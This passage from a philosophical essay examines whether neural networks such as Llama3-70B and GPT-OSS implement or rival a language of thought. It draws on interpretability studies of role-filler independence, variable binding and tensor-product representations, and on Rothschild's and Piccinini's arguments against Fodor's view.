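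This prediction is hard to refute. Finding LoT-like representations in a human-like network would confirm it, but if the network lacks them, a defender can say that its competence must differ from ours. A fair test needs a way to identify a network's competence without assuming the answer. Researchers have since made progress on this by altering a network's internal states and observing how its behaviour changes.

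### Symbols inside neural networks

A neural network would be a rival to an LoT if it performed the same functions without LoT-like representations, and it would implement an LoT if its units together made one up.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how the language model Llama3-70B infers abstract rules. In a typical task, a model is given a sequence of arbitrary items with a pattern such as ABA and has to complete a new sequence with the same pattern. Yang and colleagues found three steps: early layers convert the items into abstract variables based on the relations between them, middle layers predict the next variable, and late layers retrieve the corresponding item. This is relevant to role-filler independence and abstract content, and it looks like a partial implementation of an LoT.

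Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the patterns ABA and ABB. They estimated how a network's internal activity differs when an item plays the A role rather than the B role, then swapped the activity for one role with that for the other. The "flip rate" is how often the network then gives the answer that the opposite rule requires. A high rate means the network relies on a representation of the role that is independent of the item filling it.

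The flip rate rose from near 0% with 200 training examples to 100% with 100,000. Li and Webb also trained some networks on data in which every item appeared only as A or only as B. These networks scored close to perfectly on new problems of the same kind, but their flip rate was near 0%, compared with 98% for networks trained on items that could take either role. Networks trained on such biased data with a small vocabulary failed when the items later switched roles. The distinction between performance and competence can be measured here, because the two groups of networks had nearly equal scores on the kind of problem they were trained on but used different mechanisms.

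High flip rates also appeared in simpler networks that lack the attention mechanism of transformers, the type of network behind language models. Li and Webb conclude that varied data, rather than architecture, causes the change. If something similar is true of brains, role-filler independence may be a common solution to varied problems, so finding it would be weaker evidence for a dedicated symbolic architecture.

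Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also call variable binding, the linking of a variable to a value, a classic example of LoT-like computation. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on short programs. Given *a* = 7, *b* = *a* and *c* = *b*, for instance, it had to report the value of *c*. The chains were up to four steps long, and the programs included irrelevant chains as distractors. The network first guessed numbers at random, then used a shortcut that favoured early assignments, and finally developed a systematic way of following the chain, although nobody had built a binding operation into it. This result too bears on role-filler independence, because a variable has to remain the same variable whatever its value, and it again suggests that the network implements LoT-like computation.

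*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) is harder to classify. It tests whether networks represent structure with tensor products, the format that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues said sacrifices role-filler independence. When McCoy and colleagues replaced networks' own representations with ones calculated from a tensor-product formula, the networks' behaviour changed little. They found tensor-product structure in seven language models.

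The researchers could also edit a sentence's representation. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the representation of "polite" as describing the object and added one of "polite" as describing the subject. The language model GPT-OSS then responded as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was about 90%. In most cases the formula also worked for pairings of role and filler that the researchers had held back when fitting it, which suggests that the networks don't just store every pairing separately.

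This format is a rival to an LoT by the target article's standard, because no separate part of the total stands for "polite", and each edit changes every number in the representation. Yet the same filler can occupy different roles and be moved between them, which is most of what role-filler independence was supposed to provide. It seems more accurate to say that tensor products have role-filler independence but lack discrete constituents. McCoy and colleagues studied the structure of the representations, not how networks produce them, so their results support Chalmers's representational claim more than his computational one.

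Chalmers goes further and denies that such networks implement a symbolic algorithm at all. He says an implementation must be a finer-grained version of the same algorithm, and he thinks no symbolic algorithm could duplicate what deep networks do. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues leave the question open because the answer depends on whether the six properties constitute an LoT or are only signs of one.

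These results are also limited as evidence about minds, because the networks learned from data that infants and baboons don't have. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and the smaller networks learned from strings of symbols, so some symbol-like structure in them is unsurprising.

### Two arguments against Fodor's version

Fodor held in 1975 that nobody could learn a natural language without already having a language of thought (LoT). Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, argues that language models are a "possibility proof" to the contrary, since they learn to reason by training on text, with no prior LoT. He thinks language helps because it leaves out irrelevant detail, which makes inferences easier to draw. By his estimate, the sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million.

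The argument succeeds against the claim that a prior LoT is *necessary*. It doesn't show that people lack one, and Rothschild acknowledges that language models have much less innate structure than people do and train on vastly more text. Nor does it show that trained models reason without an LoT, because the studies of their internal workings suggest that training can produce symbol-like structure. The argument has little bearing on the 2023 thesis because, as Rothschild notes, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue for several smaller LoTs and not for a single general one that comes before natural language.

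The second argument, from Piccinini, is that any LoT must run on neurons, so the way neurons work limits what kind of LoT we could have. Fodor's version, which Piccinini calls Classical, needs digital encoding, meaning a finite set of distinct states that the brain can string together in a definite order, like the letters in a word. Although a neuron either fires an electrical spike or doesn't, the brain's work depends on the frequency and timing of spikes, which vary by degrees, and spikes don't line up into well-defined strings. Piccinini concludes that the evidence rules out a Classical LoT, but he accepts a Nonclassical one, in which ordinary neural activity represents things in a language-like way without digital encoding.

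Two readers of Piccinini's paper objected that graded neurons might give rise to discrete symbols at a higher level, as a computer's hardware can run a "virtual machine" with a different design. Piccinini answers that a virtual machine requires stored digital programs, and that there is no sign that brains have the precise timing and control that digital encoding needs. This reply takes the comparison with computers too literally, because stable, symbol-like roles evidently don't require digital parts. The networks that Li and Webb studied also work with graded activity, yet swapping one role for another can change their answer almost every time.

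Piccinini could call those networks Nonclassical, which would nearly remove his disagreement with Quilty-Dunn and colleagues over hardware, because none of their six properties involves digital encoding. He says he would welcome them as allies if they accept a Nonclassical LoT. They would still disagree about which creatures have one, because the evidence Piccinini finds convincing comes from speech, inner speech and thoughts that depend on grammar. That evidence covers people who have a natural language and doesn't support an LoT in infants or other animals.
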